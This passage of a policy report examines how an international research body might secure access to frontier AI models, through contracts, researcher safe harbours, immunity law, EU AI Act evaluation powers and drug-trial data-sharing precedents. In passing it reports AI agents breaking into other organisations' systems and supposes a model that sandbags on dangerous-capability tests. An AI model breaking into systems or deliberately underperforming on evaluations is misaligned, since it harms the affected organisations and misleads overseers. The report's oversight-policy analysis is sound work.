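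A leak could do more damage than the research body could ever pay for. The Associated Press puts the American office's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. A stolen frontier model could cost its owner far more. The developer would have to accept a limit on the body's liability, or the member governments would have to guarantee payment. The developer would probably insist that no limit apply to deliberate theft.

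The developer would also find it hard to prove that a leak came from the body, since the developer's own staff have access to the model too. If the body held its own copy of the weights, the developer could put small, harmless differences in that copy and use them to trace a stolen file. That wouldn't work for ideas, which anyone might have leaked or thought of independently.

Both sides would want the developer to hear of a dangerous flaw first. They would disagree about how long everyone else should wait. Software companies often get 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, but a problem that comes from the way developers train models may take longer to fix and may affect several companies at once. The contract could let the body warn a national institute immediately if people were in danger, and warn other developers about a shared flaw without naming the model in which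 it found it. (What the body may eventually publish is a separate negotiation.)

The suspension clause matters most to researchers in the middle of a long experiment. A developer has good reason to cut access within minutes if it sees somebody copying weights, but less reason to shut out forty scientists because it suspects one of them. The contract could let it suspend a person immediately, and the whole programme only for a short period, after which a neutral panel would decide whether the suspension should continue. The developer would also have to keep the checkpoints the scientists were using, or a two-week suspension might destroy a year's work.

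### Protection for good-faith researchers

An access agreement protects only the researchers it covers. Others study models as ordinary customers, under terms of service that often forbid what they do, such as trying to bypass a safeguard. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, argued that fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discouraged independent safety research.

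Longpre and co-authors asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the accounts of researchers who do such work. Since a researcher probing a safeguard looks much like a criminal trying to get past it, they suggested that developers let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, and that developers give suspended researchers a way to appeal.

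Developers have adopted parts of this. Several already had policies that protect people who report conventional security flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid outsiders to find ways round their models' safeguards. But OpenAI's 2025 reward scheme for biological safeguards admitted only people the company had selected, and bound them to a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, published a standard promise to protect AI research, which companies could adopt. That same month Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the measures that policymakers and developers should introduce. They wanted protection to depend on following established good practice, so that safe harbours wouldn't excuse careless work.

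The research body could write these protections into its contract. OpenAI in effect gave UK AISI a technical safe harbour when it disabled account bans for UK AISI's testers. The research body should also ask the developer to promise not to sue the body's scientists personally, including after they leave.

Such promises bind only the developer that makes them. If a model under study broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, that company could still sue and a prosecutor could bring charges. The contract would have to specify who would pay for the legal defence and the damage.

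### If the research body is an international organisation

A body that several states founded by treaty would normally have legal personality, which means it could sign contracts, own property and hire staff in its own name. It would probably also have immunity, so national courts couldn't hear a case against it without its consent. States grant immunity so that no single state, especially the host, can use its courts and police to control the organisation.

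The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations is the usual model. It protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN waives its immunity, and it makes the UN's archives inviolable, so nobody may search or seize them. A host-state agreement then settles the practical details, such as when local police may enter the building and which staff receive visas.

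Inviolable archives should appeal to a developer because neither the host country's police nor a competitor's lawyers looking for evidence could obtain the research body's notes on the developer's unreleased models. But if a model leaked and the developer suspected the research body, the developer couldn't get a court order for the access logs either, and the court might have to dismiss the case before considering the facts.

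A developer has a better chance of suing an international organisation under American law than under the UN convention. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have under American law. Foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities if the case has a close enough connection to the United States. A judge might well treat an access contract as commercial, but a developer could not count on that when signing. The statute the court interpreted also applies only to organisations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated.

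The common solution is arbitration, where the parties take a dispute to private judges whose decision binds them. The UN convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle disputes over its contracts. CERN's 2004 protocol on privileges and immunities goes further and removes CERN's immunity from enforcement of certain arbitration awards. An AI research body could agree to a panel with technical knowledge and a right to inspect the logs in private. Developers might prefer this to a court even if immunity were not an issue, because a public trial over a leaked secret could expose more of it.

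The body could instead waive its immunity in the contract. Under the UN convention, a waiver that allows a lawsuit doesn't allow the winner to seize UN property, so the developer's lawyers would want a waiver that covered both. They would also want a waiver for staff. Staff immunity usually covers only what officials do as part of their work, which can't include stealing a model, but an organisation may still claim it and delay the case. The body could promise to waive staff immunity whenever the panel found good evidence of theft.

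A developer that wins a claim against the research body can collect only what the body is able to pay. The International Tin Council, which bought and sold tin to steady its price, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors could not collect from the council's member states. A developer aware of this case would ask for insurance or a written guarantee from the member governments.

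The founders could avoid most of these problems by setting the body up as a private non-profit, as EFAI's founders did. A developer could then sue the body as it would any company. The other members would have to accept that the country where the body was registered had ordinary legal power over it, including the power to demand its documents.

### Late, short and withheld access

Even a well-drafted contract is of limited use if one side can ignore it with little consequence. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluator often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days'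 notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and said that only legal mandates would change it.

Governments have lost access too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI evaluate it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test Astra before release. Anthropic said that only US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to give others access.

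Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to be complying but declined to comment, so its part in the decision remains unclear.

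The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

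The most abrupt case came in June, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an export control directive, days after the models' release. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. The restrictions were temporary, but an international laboratory running experiments on either model would have had to stop without warning.

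No contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, because a company must obey a binding order whatever it has promised its partners. The September request is a better test of what a contract could do, since the reports mention no legal order. An access agreement could let the developer suspend work only when the law requires it. Developers would resist a clause that made them choose between the research body and their own government. They might accept a weaker clause requiring them to disclose any such request, keep the affected checkpoints and extend the agreement by the time lost.

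Britain seems to have recovered its access through diplomacy. A pooled body could ask all its members to press its case in the same way, but the US government would still decide on access to any American model. US membership would probably protect the body's access better than any clause it could negotiate with a company.

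## Access required by government

A voluntary agreement lasts only while the developer and its government both want it to. The EU had trouble getting even a voluntary agreement. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but couldn't say whether the talks would lead to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested Mythos.

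People who favour a mandate have reason to think some developers will keep refusing access. A developer that opens its models to researchers spends staff time on them and risks a leak. If the researchers find a better way to detect deception, the developer's competitors can use the method too, including those that refused access. A legal duty on every developer to provide access would remove the advantage of refusing.

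The research body would also have little to bargain with. It can offer developers expert help, but unlike a government, it can't keep a product off the market. A government could therefore demand access and share it with the body, if the law allowed that. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the most developed power of this kind.

### An evaluation under Article 92

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this group. Suppose the AI Office suspects that one of these models sandbags on tests of dangerous skills.

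The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation on two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, if the information the office has already demanded is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office could investigate sandbagging on the second ground without having to suspect the developer of breaking a rule.

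The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model.

The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it must also specify how the developer will provide access, and may set a minimum connection speed. A minimum speed would prevent a developer from complying by providing an interface too slow to use.

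Under the regulation, the Commission can request access beyond an interface, including to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Its access can match that of the developer's own employees, which is more than OpenAI gave its assessors in November. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's tests where this is needed for confidentiality, a protection that researchers using an ordinary remote interface don't have.

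The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or pick others through an open call, a standing list or public procurement. The experts must have adequate security and keep what they learn confidential. The developer can object that an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but the Commission decides.

If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to give access, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, and in urgent cases it can do so before opening formal proceedings.

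These powers give deep enough access for almost any experiment the research body might want to run, but their purpose limits how they can be used. An investigation of sandbagging in one model could require weeks of white-box work, but the Commission would have to stretch Article 92 to cover an open-ended study of how sandbagging develops in models generally.

### What the Commission has done so far

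The AI Office began with written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Office asked the makers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

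On 6 November the AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

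None of these requests gave anyone access to a model. They could still lead to an evaluation, because the first ground in Article 92 applies when the answers to such requests are insufficient. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss losses of control. The panel could issue an alert of its own. The AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

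Staffing is one constraint on the AI Office. In July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and by October it employed about 125 people. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A shortage of specialists would give the AI Office a reason to want the research body's help.

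Whether the Act covers models still in development is also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other members of parliament argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. If the critics are right, the research body might be able to study a released model under Article 92 but not the checkpoints of an unreleased one.

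### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act itself, spells out how developers should treat the outside evaluators they hire. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

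Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for evaluators early and found none. "Appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to these standards.

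The Code's rules for models already on the market come closer to providing research access. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A research body could apply under these terms, but each developer sets its own criteria for choosing applicants, and the access is still meant for assessing the risks of that developer's model.

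### A law written for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to check whether a platform's countermeasures work.

To become a "vetted researcher", a scientist must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. She must show that she needs the data and can keep them secure, and promise to make her results freely available to the public. Article 40 doesn't require her to be an EU citizen or resident.

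The researcher applies to the digital services coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the platform has its European base. For many of the largest platforms that is Ireland. She can also apply through the coordinator in her own institution's country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. If the coordinator in the platform's country approves, it grants her vetted status for that project and sends the platform a "reasoned request", so the demand comes from a regulator rather than from her.

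The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. The coordinator can also require the researcher to work in a secure environment, so it can address an objection about trade secrets without refusing the project.

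The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They give coordinators up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so the first decisions weren't due until about the end of February 2026. The clearest early result came from a simpler part of Article 40, which lets researchers collect publicly visible platform data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing such research.

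The law will soon apply to an AI developer. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until the end of December to comply with the added obligations, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Vetted researchers might then request data on how Europeans use ChatGPT and the answers they get, which would be valuable for studying, say, how the chatbot responds to users in distress. But Article 40 provides access to data about a service, and it would be a stretch to read it as covering experiments on the underlying model's weights.

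The procedure would suit a research body better than Article 92 does, because the scientist chooses the question, the regulator decides whether she qualifies, and the company can object only on fixed grounds. Legislators could write a similar rule for frontier models that gives scientists access to a model in an enclave instead of access to data.

### The position in the United States

American states have mostly required developers to disclose more about themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. Two other California proposals from 2025 dealt with auditors.

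| Measure | What it provides for | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety practices, incident reports to the state | Neither researchers nor auditors |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Neither, though developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private organisations that certify developers, who gain some protection in lawsuits | Auditors, at developers that choose certification |
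| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Registration of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | Neither, since it regulates auditors whom companies have already hired |

SB 813 relied on an incentive, and its certifiers would have checked compliance rather than done research. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it doesn't yet entitle anyone to access. President Trump firmly opposes regulating the sector, and the White House accord he signed with developers in September is voluntary.

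### Carrying a mandate across borders

A mandate gives access to the government that made it, so an international research body could benefit only if that government shared its access, hired the body, or joined other governments in a treaty.

#### A national institute passes on its access

An institute that can already test frontier models could let the body's scientists work on them too. The first difficulty is confidentiality. UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, so it would normally need their consent to share access. The AI Act requires those who apply it to protect trade secrets and source code. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries' regulators under suitable arrangements, but the body would be a research centre, not a regulator.

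Lending people would be easier than passing on files. The body could second a scientist to the institute, where she would sign the same agreements as her colleagues. She could return with new methods and any results the institute had cleared. But she could work only on what the institute was entitled to study. If a developer had provided a model so that the institute could test its hacking skills, she couldn't use it to investigate how deception arises in training.

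In September, the US government asked developers to delay UK AISI's access to new models. It would probably be even more reluctant to allow that access if the institute shared it with scientists from a dozen other countries.

#### A regulator appoints the body as its expert

The Commission could probably use this route without a new law. Its implementing regulation refers to an expert's "ownership, governance, management, personnel", which suggests that an organisation can be an expert. The body could respond to a call and then join the standing list.

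The test of independence could cause trouble, though, because the Commission must take into account any contract between the expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months. An access agreement with OpenAI could therefore count against the body even when the Commission wanted help evaluating another company's model. The Commission also considers whether it has appointed the expert before, which makes it harder for the body to have a permanent role. Neither factor automatically disqualifies an expert, but a body that relied on both contracts and mandates would have to explain why the contracts didn't compromise its independence.

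The body's scientists would also be bound by the EU's duty of professional secrecy, which continues after an appointment ends. If the body had legal immunity as an international organisation, the Commission would probably want a waiver in case a scientist broke that duty. The scientists would work on the Commission's question and couldn't keep the model for their own research afterwards.

The Act applies to American developers too. *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin on this point and adds that foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. But an order from the US government can still obstruct access. The EU took months to test Mythos after the American export control orders, and an official admitted to Agence France-Presse, in the article carried by The New Indian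 Express, that this could happen again. Whatever the legal basis of that test, a fine would do little to secure access if a company's own government had forbidden it to comply.

#### A treaty

Governments could instead agree that each would require its own companies to admit the research body. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way. Its members must let international inspectors into private chemical plants, and they pass national laws to make that possible. The United States joined in 1997 and passed its law the following year. Companies there can insist on a warrant, and inspectors may not send samples out of the country for analysis.

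An AI treaty could name research as one of its purposes and set a single confidentiality rule for all members, which would solve two problems that the other routes leave unsolved. American negotiators might ask for a ban on moving weights abroad, equivalent to the rule on samples. The body could accept this ban if its scientists could work in an enclave in the United States.

Getting the United States to join would be much harder. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the current president opposes even domestic regulation. Without the United States, the treaty could oblige France to open Mistral's models and, if China joined, China to open its developers' models, but it couldn't oblige the US government to open models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

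The members could still make access a condition of selling models in their countries. The United States has used such pressure itself. For years China prevented American regulators from inspecting Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to bar those companies from American exchanges. China signed an agreement on inspections in August 2022, and the American regulator reported full access that December. The threat worked because the companies badly wanted American investors. A threat to ban American AI models would be less convincing, because the countries making it would deprive their own businesses of tools they use every day.

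### Objections to a mandate

Developers can object that a mandate forces them to trust people they didn't choose. The Decoder reported that in May a Commission spokesman offered no specifics when reporters asked how the Commission would protect a frontier model in its hands. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. That comparison is less reassuring for weights than for documents, because a thief who copied a model could go on using it. A better reply is that a mandate needn't involve handing over a copy. The Commission can ask for access to weights on the developer's own computers, where the developer's security still protects them.

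Others worry that companies will do only what the law demands. The EU's regulation forbids technical constraints that seriously impede an evaluation, and the Commission can interview staff during an investigation. But it is hard to compel an engineer to volunteer information that nobody has asked for. Enforcement can also be slow enough that a scientist with a three-year grant would spend most of it waiting. The Commission opened its proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose the fine.

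Developers can also object that the threat of fines would end the informal cooperation they now offer. UK AISI's testers worked closely with OpenAI, but if they could help to fine the company 3 per cent of its turnover, its lawyers would want to check every answer it gave them. UK AISI can't compel developers to give it access, yet it tested Mythos while the Commission was still asking for access. This is weak evidence for the objection, since the institute had worked with Anthropic since 2024 and the Commission's powers hadn't yet taken effect.

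Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any inquiry into blame is separate. This encourages pilots and airlines to speak openly. A research mandate could encourage some of the same openness by barring regulators from using the body's findings to fine the developer that gave it access, except where people were in immediate danger. Article 92 of the EU AI Act has no such bar, because one of its purposes is to check whether the developer has complied with the law.

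## How drug companies came to share trial data with outside researchers

Drug companies used to keep most of their trial records secret, for reasons similar to those an AI developer might have. The records were expensive to produce, competitors might learn from them, and they contained private details about patients. Since about 2010, many of these companies have shared their records with outsiders, partly because a regulator required it and partly through voluntary agreements. Much of the voluntary sharing goes through an intermediary between the company and the researcher. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that a neutral third party could do the same job for AI models.

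### What forced the change

Disputes over hidden results put pressure on drug companies to share trial data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that the attorney general of New York sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data to make the antidepressant paroxetine look safe and effective for depressed children.

A few years later, governments were stockpiling Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, and reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, wanted to check whether it worked. They needed the clinical study reports, the long documents describing how a company ran a trial and what happened to the patients. In January 2011 they asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, for them. Four months later they had 16 unredacted reports totalling 25,453 pages, according to *Open data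 5 years on*. Their 2014 review concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

The EMA had just begun to release such documents. Its earlier refusals had led the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, to accuse it of "maladministration". Under that pressure it adopted a new policy in 2010 and later released more than 1.9 million pages, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. Medical journals also pushed for data sharing, and from 2013 the *BMJ* would publish a drug trial only if its authors promised to share patient data on reasonable request.

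A policy that took effect in January 2015 requires the EMA to publish clinical study reports without waiting for requests. It covers medicines that go through the EU's central approval procedure, and patients' identities are removed from the reports (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019, *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*). Companies feared that rivals would use the reports to get their own versions approved in other countries, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*. The EMA let companies black out commercially confidential passages, but only if it accepted their justification.

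Even when the law requires an agency to share data, access depends on how the agency carries out that duty. The Tamiflu reviewers found that later requests took longer and produced smaller batches of documents. In 2018, as the EMA prepared to leave London because of Brexit, it suspended publication under Policy 0070 for most medicines, and began to resume only in 2023.

### Three platforms and a public archive

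A clinical study report is mostly a company's own analysis. To redo the analysis, researchers need patient-level data, the records of what happened to each person in the trial. Three platforms handle most requests for this data.

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, a small academic group at Yale's medical school, began with one company, Medtronic. In 2014 it reached an agreement with Johnson & Johnson that gave YODA the final decision on every request. CenterWatch's *Janssen R&D launches novel trial data sharing agreement* reported that no company had handed all such decisions to a completely independent third party before. GSK launched its own request system in May 2013, which grew into ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a system several companies share. Vivli, a non-profit repository, followed in July 2018 and is now by far the largest of the three.

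| | Who decides | What researchers get | Trials on offer | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | YODA | Patient-level data on a secure platform, rarely by transfer | Over 500 | Target of 30 days for a decision, then 30 for the data |
| CSDR | An independent panel, after checks by the companies | Patient-level data on an analysis platform | 3,072 in April 2024 | 5.5 months on average, for four requests from 2021 |
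| Vivli | Varies by company | Patient-level data in a secure workspace, or by download with permission | 8,711 in October 2026 | Usually two to five months for approval of Roche data |
| EMA, Policy 0070 | Nobody needs to approve a project | Anonymised reports | Reports on centrally assessed medicines | None once the EMA has published |

Drug companies differ in who decides whether outside researchers get their trial data. Roche leaves the decision to an independent panel that Vivli manages, according to the data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026 report on one of its cancer trials. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* collects other companies' rules. Novo Nordisk promises not to interfere with its review board. MSD reviews applications itself and asks outside scientists for input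 "as needed". Pfizer tried a compromise in 2014 in which its own committee could approve a request, but any refusal went to an independent panel for a binding decision.

Pfizer's rule might appeal to an AI developer that wants to handle requests it welcomes quickly and keep outsiders out of routine decisions. The rule requires independent judgement when the company wants to refuse a request, which is where its self-interest does the most damage, and adds little work when the company approves one.

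### One request, from proposal to publication

Suppose a statistician wants to know whether one of Johnson & Johnson's schizophrenia drugs causes more weight gain in women than in men. She starts with YODA's public list of trials. If the one she wants is missing, she can ask about it, or look at a separate list of trials that YODA can't share. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) gives some reasons a trial might be on that second list, such as being unfinished or testing a product that a regulator hasn't yet approved.

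She then writes a proposal. According to the Yale School of Public Health's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, updated in January 2026, she must belong to an institution that can oversee research and sign a contract for her, and everyone on her team must declare conflicts of interest and take training. YODA checks that the project has a clear scientific purpose, that the data could answer the question, and that a summary of the data wouldn't be enough. It rejects requests that serve a lawsuit or a commercial interest.

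Johnson & Johnson also sees the proposal and reports whether anyone connected with the company is already doing similar work, but an overlap doesn't block the request. If YODA can't judge the science itself, it asks experts with no ties to YODA or the company, then consults its steering committee. YODA publishes the proposal, the company's assessment, any outside reviews and its decision.

After approval, her university signs a renewable one-year data use agreement. She gets an account on a secure platform with standard statistical software. She can upload other approved datasets to the platform but can't copy or download the patient data. For five years after the project ends, she can still open the data to answer questions about her paper, but any new analysis needs a new application. This continued access suits replication well, and the November placements at OpenAI offer nothing equivalent.

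YODA's site recently listed 215 publications from 166 projects. Johnson & Johnson says that YODA has approved the majority of requests for its data.

### Where requests fail

CSDR has published the most complete record of what happens to applications, a *Metrics* page that covers all 757 proposals it received between May 2013 and the end of March 2024.

| Stage | Got through | Refused | Researcher withdrew or stopped replying | Still in progress |
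|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checks | 593 | 26 | 134 | 4 |
| Independent panel | 484 | 91 | 17 | 1 |
| Data sharing agreement | 384 | 4 | 60 | 36 |
| Preparing the data | 374 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

About half the proposals ended with data that researchers could use. By then, 129 had led to a publication, or 17 per cent of all proposals and about a third of those that got data. Another 47 teams still expected to publish.

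More proposals failed because researchers dropped them than because they were refused. The companies and the panel turned down 117 between them, and some of those researchers were invited to try again. Another 218 ended before the data were ready because the researchers withdrew or stopped responding. Withdrawals also outnumbered denials at Vivli, which by 1 October 2026 had received 2,233 requests, approved 1,054 and denied 281, while researchers had withdrawn 865. (Vivli lists another 228 as in progress and 104 as needing revisions, so some requests must fall into more than one category.) It also counted 646 publications.

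Some of the people who withdrew probably found better data or lost their funding, but the procedure itself also puts people off. *Opening clinical trial data*, written by researchers who had made four requests through CSDR, called it "time consuming and demotivating". Contracts are part of the problem, since 60 proposals passed scientific review and then stalled at the contract stage. CSDR notes that institutions can greatly shorten this stage by accepting the standard contract instead of negotiating their own.

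Companies can exclude a proposal at the first check because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They did so only twice in almost eleven years, although they had been very worried about competitors before sharing began. This may be because competitors did not apply, knowing that they would have to describe their plans in public.

The companies kept much more control over which trials appeared on the list. Researchers can ask a sponsor about a trial that isn't listed. By September 2022 they had asked about 1,791 unlisted studies across all sponsors, and the sponsors had refused 1,034 of them, or 58 per cent. The independent panel rejected only 16 per cent of the proposals it decided. Similarly, *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* audited 203 trials that had supported US registration of cancer drugs over a decade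 and found that only 91 were eligible for an independent request.

Many refusals have ordinary explanations. GSK refused access to 86 studies for reasons listed in *Reasons why access cannot be provided (enquiries for GSK studies)*. It had no data for 29 of them and no legal authority to share 21. Nine were in a foreign language. Another 22 were waiting for a journal to accept GSK's own paper, the reason GSK had the most control over.

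An independent panel would therefore be much less useful to the research body if developers could choose which models it ruled on. A developer could accept every decision the panel made and still exclude its most worrying model.

### Medtronic's two reviews

YODA's first case was more like commissioned research than a library of data. The medical device maker Medtronic sold rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons used it to fuse vertebrae without having to take bone from the patient's hip. The company's published trials had reported very few complications. A later review of public data put the risk 10 to 50 times higher, and the US Food and Drug Administration had warned of life-threatening swelling when surgeons used the product in the neck, according to *Failure or success of search strategies to identify adverse effects*.

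Medtronic agreed in August 2011 to give its full trial data to Yale. It also gave Yale a grant of about $2.5 million to pay for the work. Yale then invited applications from research groups and chose two, from Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York in England. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* reports that both groups worked towards a common set of aims, but each wrote its own analysis plan and deposited it before starting.

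Both teams published their reviews in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013. They found that the protein had little or no clinical advantage over a bone graft, although the York team found that it fused bones more often. The Oregon team also concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented the protein's benefits and harms.

The two reviews differed on cancer. Oregon estimated that patients who received the protein were about three and a half times as likely to have cancer after two years, a statistically significant result. York estimated that they were about twice as likely, with a range of uncertainty that included no effect. Both teams warned that there were very few cases. Anyone who read only one review would have got a false idea of how settled the question was.

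Commissioning two teams roughly doubles the cost of the analysis, but the company has to prepare its data only once. A research body could also commission two teams to test a contested claim about a model, for example that a new training method has removed its tendency to deliberately underperform on tests. The teams could work under separate plans, with neither seeing the other's results until both had finished. Medtronic gave its money to Yale, which chose the teams, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose their embedded evaluators themselves.

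### Study 329

The other well-documented case was less friendly. It involved Study 329, one of the paroxetine trials behind the New York lawsuit. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents either paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. The 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

In 2013 a group of researchers invited companies to correct misreported trials and said that outsiders would do it if the companies did not. GSK stood by the published article on one of its trials. A team that included some of the company's long-standing critics then applied to reanalyse the trial's data, and GSK approved the team's plan in just over five weeks.

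Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, found that paroxetine did no better than the placebo on any measure specified in the original plan. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, less than the 4-point difference defined as meaningful in the plan. The original article had relied on four measures that weren't in the plan.

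This part of the reanalysis didn't depend on the most sensitive records. Le Noury and colleagues' figures matched those in GSK's internal report, which the company had already put online. A careful reader of that report and the original plan could have reached much the same conclusion about whether the drug worked.

To assess harms, however, the team needed the case report forms, about 77,000 pages on which doctors had written down what happened to each patient. GSK made them available only through a remote desktop, which let the researchers view the forms on GSK's system but not print or download anything. After months of use, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* that the system required several passwords several times over and that software outside the remote desktop couldn't access the data. GSK's chief medical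 officer replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* that he was sorry they had had difficulty and that the company had built the system to help research.

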